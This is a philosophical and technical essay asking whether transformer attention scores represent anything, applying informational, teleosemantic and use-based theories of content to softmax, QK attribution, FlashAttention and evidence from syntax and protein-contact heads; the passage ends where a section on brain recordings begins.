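# Do transformer attention scores represent anything? Theories of mental representation applied to attention

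## What is an attention score, and what would make it a representation?

An attention score is a number that a transformer computes for a pair of tokens in a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, in 2017, and it became the standard design for large language models. The score helps determine how much information the network moves from one token's position to the other's.

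People who study transformers often describe attention in terms of meaning. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest that some parts of a network may specialise in linking pronouns to the nouns they stand for, and others in linking properties to the objects that have them. A high score between "she" and "Maria" could then be read as meaning that "she" refers to Maria. Whether a score can mean anything depends on what makes an inner state be about something, which theories of representation in the philosophy of mind try to explain. Philosophers developed those theories mainly for brains and beliefs, and only a handful of works apply them to attention, so much of the argument has to apply a general theory to published experiments.

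### The computation in one head

A typical language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens so far. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the first vector for "cat" carries information about that token but not about the word before it. The model's layers then gradually add information from the context.

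Much of the vocabulary for what happens next comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a learned matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. The layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

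A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. Multi-layer perceptrons transform the stream at each position separately, and attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices and works on a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

Take one head and the text "Maria sang. She", with the model about to predict what follows "She". From the residual stream at "She" the head computes a vector called the query, by multiplying the stream by a matrix $W_Q$. From the stream at each earlier position it computes a key, with a second matrix $W_K$. The usual gloss is that the query expresses what a token is looking for and the key what a token can be matched by. That is a helpful picture and no more: both are lists of numbers, and training has set the matrices that produce them. The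 score for receiving position $i$ and supplying position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. The dot in the numerator means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. Longer vectors tend to give larger dot products, and the division by $\sqrt{d}$ compensates for that.

In a made-up example, $d = 4$ and the query for "She" is (2, 1, 0, 1). The head also scores "She" against itself, but we leave that score out to keep the sum short.

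| Earlier token | Key | Dot product | Score $s$ | $e^s$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| sang | (0, 1, 3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| full stop | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The last two columns show softmax, which raises the constant $e$ (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, here 11.11. The resulting attention weights are positive and add up to one, so a token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. A head's attention pattern on a text is the full set of its weights for that text.

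Authors use the term "attention score" for different quantities. Beckmann and Queloz use it for the number after softmax, while Elhage and colleagues use it for the number that goes into softmax. The second convention is better here because it lets us call the number before softmax the score and the number after it the weight.

The head now uses these weights to move information to "She". A third matrix, $W_V$, computes a value vector for each earlier token, and the head adds these vectors together, each multiplied by its token's weight. If the values for the three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sum is (0.76, 0.33), which comes mostly from Maria, with smaller contributions from the other two tokens. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts this sum into a vector of the same size as the residual stream at "She", and the head adds it there. Later layers can then use any information the vector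 contains, such as that the name is singular and usually a woman's.

Elhage and colleagues show that this procedure has two largely independent halves. The QK circuit, made up of the query and key matrices, determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit, made up of the value and output matrices, determines what the head copies from there. To support this split, they imagine running the model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and some technical details are set aside, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

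The split between the QK and OV circuits causes errors, which they found in the smallest models. A single head in a one-layer model can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", but it then also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because its QK circuit relates "keep" to "in" and "at", its OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and no part of the head handles all three words together. The split also narrows what a single score could be about, because neither the value vector nor the word the model goes on to predict is used to compute it.

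One can compute the score without separate queries and keys, by multiplying $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together in advance and applying the result directly to the two residual streams. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The score is linear in each stream when the other is held constant, so anyone who can break the two streams down into features (directions that researchers have linked to recognisable properties) can also break the score down into a sum of terms. Most of these terms pair one feature at the receiving position with one at the supplying position. A score of 2 may therefore be the sum of many small terms, and two scores of 2 in the same head may come from quite different terms.

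### Vehicle, content and error

A car's fuel gauge illustrates what philosophers mean by representation. When the needle points to the quarter mark, its position is the vehicle, meaning the physical state that does the representing, and the content is that the tank is a quarter full. A row of lit bars could carry the same content, and the same needle position on a different dial could represent oil pressure instead. Content also sets a standard of correctness, so if the needle is stuck at the quarter mark when the tank is empty, the gauge misrepresents the tank.

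The setting of a fuel-line valve, by contrast, has effects and can be badly chosen, but it doesn't misrepresent anything.

Computer scientists often use the word "representation" for any intermediate activity in a network. Attention scores are trivially representations in this sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a narrower sense, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. Whether attention scores meet this narrower definition is an open question.

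Interpretability research tends to blur vehicle and content, as the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* documents for the word "feature". One influential paper on image classifiers uses the word both for things inside the network, connected by weights, and for the eyes and whiskers of a cat. It is easy to make the same mistake with attention. The large number linking "She" to "Maria" is a possible vehicle, but identifying it doesn't establish what it is about, if anything.

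Assigning a content to attention scores doesn't settle whether they are representations, either. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) give the most careful assignment so far in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*. They interpret all the scores of a given head as values of a single property, which belongs to that head and results from combining the properties its keys stand for. In the example, the score of 2 is the value of this property for "She" from the point of view of "Maria", and the score of 1 is its value from the point of view of "sang". They say explicitly that such a semantics does not explain what makes a state representational, or why it has one content rather than another. Theories of content try to answer those questions.

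A theory of representation is usually tested by whether it allows for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Suppose a mental state represented whatever causes it. Crumpled paper caused the state on this occasion, so the state would represent cats or crumpled paper, and neither this nor any other apparent error would be a mistake. A better theory has to specify which causes determine the content, so that a state produced by some other cause can be an error. A theory that gives content to attention scores would likewise have to distinguish a mistaken high score from a correct one about something unexpected.

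### Four accounts of content

Informational theories start from correlation. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict 1981 definition, a state carries the information that something is the case only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, its probability is one. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door, provided nothing else in the neighbourhood would ring it. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability. On either definition, a state carries information about too many things for correlation alone to settle what it represents. The needle of a fuel gauge correlates with the fuel level, but also with the current in the wire behind the dashboard. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If correlation were enough,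 these cells would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture all at once. Correlation also doesn't account for error. A person wearing glasses that flip the scene reaches to the wrong side, even though their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's.

Teleosemantic theories add functions. Most of their defenders hold that an item's function is whatever effect explains why items of its kind were selected. Hearts pump and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them, and a heart too damaged to pump still has pumping as its function. In Dretske's later theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can misrepresent because things can fail at their functions. Several of these philosophers count learning as a form of selection alongside biological evolution,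 and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of a language model also qualifies. The fuel gauge is an imperfect example because it has its function only because engineers intended it to, whereas these theories are meant to explain content that does not depend on anyone's prior intentions.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan shifted the focus from the causes of a state to its consumer, the process or creature that takes the state as input and acts on it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the consumers are the nearby beavers, which dive. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, similarly holds that the content of a monkey's alarm call is determined by the behaviour of the monkeys who respond. On a consumer-based theory, a state's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers exist. For example, small dark moving things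 trigger a visual state in frogs that makes them snap. The state means that there is food, because snapping has helped frogs only when food was there. The state may even be wrong most of the time, as long as it has been right often enough for frogs to benefit.

Millikan's theory is thus both teleosemantic and consumer-based. The labels are compatible because the first concerns where a function comes from and the second concerns what uses the state. For an animal, we can usually answer both questions together. For an attention head, we can answer one without the other, because evidence about the function's origin comes from how training shaped the head's matrices, while evidence about the score's use comes from what the weighted sum and later layers do with it.

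On use-based theories, whether a state represents something depends on what it actually does in the system. A working fuel gauge sealed behind a panel, with no driver to read it and no warning light attached, carries information that nothing uses. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that other parts could process, and whether other parts actually process it. Only the last requires the state to have a causal effect. Some philosophers also think a state's role determines its content, so that what it means depends on which inputs cause it, how it combines with other states and what it leads to. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory combines use with correlation. A component represents a property when it correlates with that property and the correlation helps to explain how the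 system performs a task that selection or learning has stabilised.

### Three tests for a neural network

None of this specifies what an experimenter should measure. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes three conditions from the philosophical literature that most parties to the debate accept in some form, and makes each testable on a network. She divides the network at an intermediate activation into an upstream part, which produces the activation from the input, and a downstream part, which turns it into an output. The activations represent a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, if they carry information about the property, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if an activation could at least in principle misrepresent the property.

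The standard tool for the first test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations alone. In a well-known case that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. This shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it, since a probe can pick up something that the rest of the network ignores. In Harding's version of the second test, the experimenter therefore removes the information, changing as little else as possible, and checks whether performance suffers. For the third, the experimenter alters the activation so that the downstream part treats the input as having a different label.

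One of her examples shows the reason for the third test. BERT, a language model that researchers have adapted to judge grammar, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation may be false, but it makes sense only if some state in the model stands for part of speech and is wrong in this case.

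*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third test, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation by itself explains why a system succeeds or fails. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out conditions for beliefs and treats the test as redundant for that purpose. For attention scores, however, the test looks indispensable. A score that rises when a pronoun and a name belong together, and that affects the output, would pass the first two tests, but so might the setting of an automatic valve that opens further as the engine demands more fuel. The possibility of error would distinguish the score from the valve setting.

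Applying the tests to scores also goes beyond Harding, whose own examples concern vectors such as the residual stream at some layer. A score is an intermediate activation too, with the QK circuit upstream and softmax, the weighted sum and the later layers downstream. But the weighted sum depends on the value vectors as well as the scores, so a change in the output may reflect what information the head moved as much as which position it came from. Harding also offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, and does not claim that they are jointly necessary and sufficient.

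An attention score could pass all three tests without the language model having a mind. Harding restricts her account to subpersonal representation, which is representation by parts of a system. A patch of visual cortex, for example, can represent an edge without believing anything about it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they hold that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those dispositions inconclusive.

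### Three readings of a score

The score of 2 between "She" and "Maria" can be read in at least three ways. On the relational reading, it stands for a relation between the two tokens, such as one referring to the other, and it is mistaken when that relation does not hold. Mallory defends a view of this kind in *Formats of representation in large language models*, arguing that the distances between activations carry content and that attention heads make that content available to the rest of the network by computing with those distances.

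On the more modest pointer reading, the score picks out the position of "Maria" so that the head can retrieve what is stored there, but it doesn't describe what is stored.

On the control reading, the score only sets how much information flows from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues describe heads as moving information, and Beckmann and Queloz describe them as routers. Both descriptions fit this reading well, though neither group concludes that the score represents nothing. If that conclusion is right, a score can be more or less useful for predicting the next token, but it can't be true or false of anything.

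## Which number inside an attention head could carry content?

All three readings interpret the score, but other numbers in the head might be better candidates for carrying content. One is the weight of 0.67, which multiplies Maria's value vector. Others are the head's learned matrices, which stay the same across texts, and the attention pattern. A score is also a sum, and one of its terms could be about something even if the total is not. These candidates respond differently when the surrounding text changes, so content that fits one may be impossible for another.

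### What softmax keeps

Suppose the scores for "She" were 7, 6 and 5 instead of 2, 1 and 0. The weights would be exactly the same. Adding 5 to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^5$, which multiplies their total by $e^5$ as well, and the division cancels it. Mathematicians call this property shift invariance. It means that the weights depend only on differences between scores: for two supplying positions $j$ and $k$,

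$$\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$$

So if Maria's score changes from 2 to 7 and the other scores rise by the same amount, nothing after softmax changes. A score of zero also doesn't separate related tokens from unrelated ones. Scores are like the heights of hills measured from an unknown reference level, which show how much taller one hill is than another but not how far either rises above the sea. Comparisons between heads are risky for a similar reason. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) standardises its measure of what drives the scores before comparing heads, because each head has its own softmax. Within one head, the spread of the scores matters, and doubling all three raises Maria's weight from 0.67 to 0.87.

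Heads with a learned attention sink, an extra score in the softmax that belongs to no token, are an exception. Adding 5 to every token's score but not to the sink's changes the weights, so the sink's score serves as a reference point for the absolute level of the tokens' scores. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a coding model from October 2026 that uses a learned sink.

Weights have the opposite problem. Suppose the text contains a second name, Clara, which scores 2, and every other score stays the same.

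| Token | Score | Weight without Clara | Weight with Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| sang | 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| full stop | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Clara | 2 | – | 0.40 |

Maria's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.40 although its score has not changed, so a weight depends on more than one pair of tokens.

Someone who takes the weight to be the vehicle could reply that the weight on "Maria" should fall when the text mentions a second woman, because "She" is then less likely to mean Maria. But the weight would fall by the same amount if the fourth token were a second mention of Maria. Each mention would get 0.40, even though there was no other candidate. One could add the two weights to get 0.80, but then the content belongs to a group of weights and not to any single one. A weight looks more like a share of a fixed total, which the head has to distribute in full even when no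 token is relevant.

This competition can affect the model's output. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes "absence" rules, in which a feature suppresses an output by attracting attention while contributing little to it.

The score of "Maria" is 1 higher than that of "sang" with or without Clara, and with or without the added 5. If content has to make a difference to later processing, a score can usefully carry only comparative content, such as that "Maria" scores 1 higher than "sang" for "She". This comparison involves three tokens, so a theory on which the score represents a relation between two of them has to explain how the comparison represents that relation.

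### Different weights, same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls a head's weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and shows that they often aren't. Take a head with the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The third value vector lies halfway between the other two, so moving weight from the third token to the first two in equal parts doesn't change the output.

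For the general condition, let $v_j$ be the value vector of token $j$ after the output matrix. The weights are not identifiable if there are numbers $c_j$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_j c_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j c_j v_j = 0$$

Adding a small enough multiple of these numbers to the weights doesn't change the output or the total of one, and every weight stays positive because softmax weights are all above zero. Such numbers must exist when the text has at least two more tokens than the value vector has entries. For value vectors with 64 entries, that means 66 tokens, about a short paragraph. Shorter texts can have them too if one value vector happens to equal a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to one, as in the example.

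Brunner and colleagues also propose a measure called effective attention, which removes the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output. They computed it for BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, and its correlation with the raw weights fell as the passages got longer. BERT's middle-layer heads had seemed to attend heavily to the token that separates segments of text, but this peak disappeared in effective attention.

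Effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as shares. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) modify the subtraction so that the weights still add up to one, and offer a proof that none of them can be negative. But with the three value vectors above, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33, which contradicts the proof. Their experiments don't depend on the proof, and the model's predictions changed when they replaced one modified pattern with another.

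This ambiguity weakens the case for the weight as a vehicle less than it first appears to, because it arises only when inferring the weights from the head's output. Given a text and its learned matrices, a head computes exactly one set of weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that Brunner and colleagues analysed only the mixing step, and that the number of dimensions in the key vectors also matters. All the scores for a receiving token come from one query vector with few dimensions, so the head may have been unable to produce some of the alternative weights with the keys it had.

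The result does challenge a consumer-based theory that treats the later layers as the consumers. Those layers receive the weighted sum, not the weights, so they can't respond differently to 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.45, 0.45, 0.1. The same is true of the scores behind those weights. The problem goes away if the consumer is the step inside the head that computes the weighted sum, because that step uses every weight.

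### The pattern and the matrices

Researchers usually draw an attention pattern as a grid, with a row for each receiving token, but no step in the head uses the grid as a whole. Softmax works on one row at a time, and the weighted sum for "She" uses only the row for "She". Later layers can combine the head's outputs at several positions, but by then only mixtures of value vectors are left. If a vehicle needs something that uses it, a row is the largest part of the pattern that plausibly qualifies, which counts against reading the whole grid as a single picture of, say, a sentence's grammatical structure.

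The learned matrices, by contrast, are permanent and the same for every text. Mallory distinguishes the content stored in a network's parameters from the content of the activations that pass through it. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are parameters, so they can't be about this "She" and this "Maria". At most they could carry something general, for example that pronouns tend to go with names. A matrix could be wrong by carrying a bad generalisation, whereas a score could be wrong even when the generalisation is good, if the particular case is an exception to it.

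The matrices of a single head may not be the right unit. Bushnaq and colleagues broke down the matrices of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple parts chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. In the attention layer they studied most closely, every query and key part spanned more than one head.

One pair of parts in that layer is active on almost every token and raises the scores of nearby positions. The head that attends most strongly to the previous token, which researchers would normally call the "previous token head", puts only about 60% of its attention there, and other heads in the layer share the tendency. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. If one mechanism sets scores in several heads, the vehicle for "this token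 came just before" may be a group of scores, one from each head. This evidence comes from one small model, and larger models may distribute the behavior across heads differently.

### One term of a score

Kamath and colleagues call their method for listing the terms of a score QK attribution. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that researchers train for this purpose, first rewrites the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias and a leftover error. Write $z_a(i)$ for the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$, $q_a$ for the query vector that this feature would produce on its own at strength one, and $k_b$ for the key vector that feature $b$ would produce. The bias contributes $q_0$ to every query and $k_0$ to every key. Leaving the error aside, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the score out in full, which in this notation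 gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Big(\sum_a\sum_b z_a(i)\,z_b(j)\;q_a\cdot k_b \;+\; \sum_a z_a(i)\;q_a\cdot k_0 \;+\; \sum_b z_b(j)\;q_0\cdot k_b \;+\; q_0\cdot k_0\Big)$$

The interesting terms are the feature pairings in the double sum. Maria's score of 2 might be the sum of 1.5 from pairing "female pronoun" with "woman's name", 0.8 from pairing "start of a sentence" with "subject of the last sentence", and −0.3 from everything else.

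Real scores do mix grounds in this way. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and ends with a later "Aunt Mary", and the model continued with "Sue". In the heads involved, "Mary" features on the query side interacted with "token after Mary" features on the key side, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with each other. Pairings between these two groups contributed little. The query bias also interacted with features for names in general, which suggests that these heads favour names whatever the query. Any content assigned to the total score would have to cover all of these interactions, whereas a single term might have a definite content.

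Shift invariance applies to terms as well. In the formula, the second group and the last product contain nothing that varies with the supplying position $j$. They add the same amount to every score in the row, and softmax cancels them. A term can therefore be large and completely idle. (In models with rotary position encoding, which adjusts queries and keys according to the distance between them, the cancellation need not be exact.)

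QK attribution explains a position's score but does not by itself explain how positions compete for weight. Adding Clara to the text lowers Maria's weight to 0.40, although every term in Maria's score stays the same. Explaining the 0.40 also requires the terms for each rival position. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method produces terms for every position, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory terms that matter. They also alter individual features to see how the model's answer changes, which gives evidence about whether the model uses these terms.

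In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B and another small model texts that place objects in labelled boxes, followed by a question such as which box holds the jam. They split a head's scores into a term that depends on the order in which the objects appear, a term that depends on the object's identity, and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order term gave some support to one wrong box and the identity term to another, which looks a little like error at the level of terms. Such support for wrong boxes is easy to miss after softmax. If terms are vehicles of content, a score could favour the right token while one of its terms is wrong.

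However, the terms depend on how one divides the score. Lee and colleagues decide in advance which features to look for, and where the order part and the identity part overlap, the shared portion counts towards whichever part they take out first. Bushnaq and colleagues divide the matrices instead of the residual stream, and get different terms that add up to the same score. One of these divisions may well match how the network works, but anyone who says that a term represents something has to show that the division is the right one. Saying that the score itself represents something doesn't require that argument.

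### Does a vehicle have to last?

A table of scores and weights is a slightly misleading picture of what happens on a chip, although a standard implementation of attention does build one. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) describes how, in that implementation, the chip writes all the scores to its main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back to mix the values. A text of 100,000 tokens would need ten billion scores for each head.

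*FlashAttention* (2022) gives the same result without storing the full table. It is a fused kernel, a program for a graphics chip that combines several steps and keeps the intermediate results out of main memory. The kernel works through the keys and values in blocks. For each block, it computes the scores in the chip's small, fast memory, exponentiates them, adds the block's values, weighted by these exponentials, to a running sum, and discards the scores. It also tracks the highest score so far and the running total of the exponentials.

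In Dao's version, the kernel divides only once, at the end. For "She", it subtracts the highest score from all three scores and gets exponentials of 1, 0.37 and 0.14. It multiplies each value by its exponential and adds the results to get (1.14, 0.50), then divides by the sum of the exponentials, 1.50, to get (0.76, 0.33), as before. The kernel doesn't compute the weight of 0.67 in this process, but it does so briefly in training, when it recomputes scores and weights block by block to work out how the matrices should change.

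Shift invariance makes the subtraction harmless, and different kernels subtract different amounts. FlashAttention-4, a later kernel that *AVO* (2026) describes, corrects the running output whenever a new block raises the maximum. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) subtracts a fixed amount where every token can attend to every other, which makes those corrections unnecessary. The same head can therefore produce different intermediate numbers for the same text, depending on the software. Dao reported in 2023 that FlashAttention was already widely used to train and run large transformers.

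A number that exists only briefly can still represent something. A beaver's tail slap is over almost at once, but it means danger to the beavers that dive. A vehicle only has to last until its consumer has acted on it, and the score does, since the kernel uses it to set the contribution of a value vector before discarding it. The score's short duration matters only for a supposed consumer that comes later, such as the next layer.

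The requirement that a vehicle have its own storage place is also too strong. Features in the residual stream all share the same set of numbers. If sharing ruled out representation, the board positions that researchers found in the Othello model would not count, and neither would most of what interpretability research studies. A more reasonable requirement is that some state in the computation varies with the content, that later steps depend on that state, and that an experimenter could change it without changing everything else. The score inside a fused kernel meets this requirement. The weight meets it less neatly, because its effect comes from an exponential and a running total together.

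Linear attention is the harder case. In its simplest form it drops the exponential and the division, and what remains can be rearranged:

$$\sum_j (q\cdot k_j)\,v_j \;=\; \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

On the left, a layer computes a number for every pair of tokens and uses it to mix the values. On the right, the layer combines all the keys and values into one matrix of fixed size, which it can update with each new token, and then multiplies this matrix by the query. The output is identical, but no step on the right computes a number for the pair "She" and "Maria".

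Mallory holds that a relation between activations represents something only if some operation exploits it, and contrasts attention with older recurrent networks, which compress a text into one state and never compute how two tokens' vectors relate. This argument doesn't settle whether the linear attention layer on the right has a vehicle for the pair "She" and "Maria". The layer's output depends on how well the query matches each key, exactly as it does on the left, so in one sense the layer exploits the match. But an experimenter couldn't change that match alone, because no state holds it. Altering Maria's entry in the matrix would also alter how Maria matches every later query. On a theory that ties content to states inside a system, the layer therefore has no vehicle for the pair. On a theory that considers only how outputs depend on inputs, either both layers have a vehicle or neither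 does.

Linear attention is now common enough for this to matter. Of the 101 language models with published designs that Raschka tallies in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, fifteen have linear-attention layers and another seven have related recurrent layers. These layers are more elaborate than the formula above, with gates that let old material fade. Only one of the 101 models has no ordinary attention. Raschka explains in *Hybrid attention* that designers keep some because a fixed-size state can't preserve every earlier token separately, while an attention layer can go back to individual ones. Qwen models commonly use three recurrent layers for each softmax layer.

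Other models keep softmax but compute fewer scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, combines this approach with linear attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists 69 linear-attention layers among the model's 93. In the other 24, a small separate component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens, and the main heads compute scores only for those. At the full context of about a million tokens, the main heads score at most one in every 512 earlier tokens.

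## What information do attention scores carry?

The score between "She" and "Maria" lasts long enough to affect what a model predicts. The simplest way to test whether it is also about something comes from informational theories, which look at what it correlates with. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on these correlations from text, proteins and human brains.

Most of that evidence concerns weights, but much of it also applies to scores. Softmax preserves the ranking within a row, so the word with the highest weight also has the highest score. A head computes each row of weights from a row of scores, so the row of scores carries at least as much information as the row of weights. A single score may not carry as much information as its corresponding weight, because each weight depends on the whole row of scores.

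### Certainty, probability and bits

In symbols, Dretske's strict definition is that a state $r$ carries the information that something is $F$ when

$$P(F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ stands for what the receiver already knows. The second condition excludes facts that were certain anyway. Dretske demanded certainty because he wanted information to survive copying. If A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A should carry the information that C. Any lower threshold breaks the chain. With copies that are each right 95% of the time, the chance that every step went right falls below one half after fourteen copies.

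Hardly any state of a trained network meets this standard for facts about grammar, because even a good head sometimes picks the wrong word. The weaker requirement of raising the probability, $P(F \mid r) > P(F)$, is a low bar, and it doesn't distinguish a faint correlation from a strong one. Mutual information does, by measuring in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other on average:

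$$I(R;F) = \sum_{r,f} P(r,f)\,\log_2 \frac{P(r,f)}{P(r)\,P(f)}$$

It is zero when the two are independent.

In a hypothetical example, an attention head processes 1,000 verbs, each with ten earlier words, one of which is the verb's subject. An attention weight counts as high if it is above 0.3.

| | High weight | Low weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Other word | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
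| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The probability that a given earlier word is the subject is 10% overall and 64% when the weight is high (800 of 1,250 pairs). The 64% figure falls short of the certainty that Dretske's condition requires, but it easily meets the weaker condition. The initial uncertainty about each pair is 0.47 bits, and knowing whether the weight is high removes an average of 0.21 bits.

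The 64% depends on the base rate. If each verb had 25 earlier words and the head gave high weights to subjects and to other words at the same rates as before, 2,000 weights would be high and 800 would fall on subjects, so the probability would be 40%.

A head that ignores grammar can also do well. Suppose the word just before the verb is the subject in 600 of the 1,000 cases. A head that always attends to the previous word then raises the probability from 10% to 60%, almost as much as the first head does. To detect such a head, we can use conditional mutual information, $I(R;F \mid D)$, which measures what the weight adds once the distance $D$ between the words is known. It is zero for the previous-word head. A study of syntactic heads therefore needs a baseline that accounts for word order.

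### Heads that track grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues used such a baseline in *What Does BERT Look at?* (2019). They took newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated for grammar and checked how often each head, at a given word, attended most to that word's grammatical partner. One of BERT's heads linked direct objects to their verbs correctly 86.8% of the time, while always guessing the word at the best fixed distance was right 40.0% of the time. The best head for particles, such as the "up" in "give up", reached 99.1%, but this was a smaller improvement because the fixed guess already reached 91.4%.

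Later work found similar heads. The survey *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) lists heads for subjects, objects, the complements of prepositions, and adjectival and adverbial modifiers. Some put nearly all their weight on one word, while others spread it over many. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, study four heads that earlier researchers had picked out from the 144 in the smallest GPT-2. In each head, the word a verb attends to most is its subject at least 10% more often than the word-order baseline predicts, which for subjects is the word immediately before the verb.

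Searching 144 heads for a dozen relations will turn up some matches by luck. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe a related problem in research on whether different models organise information in similar ways. Accidental correlations are more likely in larger models, and many of the reported similarities disappeared when a later team corrected for this. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 86.8% and 40.0%. When the gap is small, researchers can guard against lucky matches by choosing the head on one set of sentences and testing it on another.

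So some heads carry information about grammar beyond what word order supplies. This information is limited to particular heads and particular grammatical relations, and a large score in another head may have nothing to do with grammar.

### Contacts in proteins

Proteins allow a cleaner test, because the sequence given to the model does not include information on which parts of the protein touch. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, so two residues (links in the chain) can touch even when a hundred others lie between them. Researchers train protein language models much as they train BERT, by hiding some residues and having the model predict them, and the models discussed here are never given the protein's shape.

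*BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) compared attention in five such models with structures known from laboratory work. In the best head of each model, between about 45% and 63% of the weights above 0.3 connected residues in contact, compared with 1.3% of all residue pairs. The increase is far larger than in the invented example, and the base rate is much lower.

In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (2020), Rao, Meier and colleagues fitted a simple regression to predict contacts from the attention weights of all the heads together, using only 20 proteins of known structure. With the largest model, the regression outperformed a leading method that infers contacts from collections of related proteins. A regression can't learn much about folding from 20 proteins, so most of the information must already have been in the attention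 weights.

Later work makes it less clear what that information is about. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so the two vary together over evolution. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) found that ESM-2, a widely used model, stores statistics of this kind and predicts contacts from short stretches of sequence that it has learned to pair. They were following up on the finding that structure predictors built on such models gave physically implausible shapes for variants of known proteins. They analysed the model's predictions, not its individual scores, but their result suggests that a high score in a contact head could correlate with either residues that touch or residues that have evolved together.

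### Predicting brain activity from attention weights

Researchers also test whether attention weights can predict a person's brain activity as they read or hear the same text as the model. They give the model the text, fit a regression from its internal numbers to the recorded brain activity, and test the regression on recordings that were not used to fit it.

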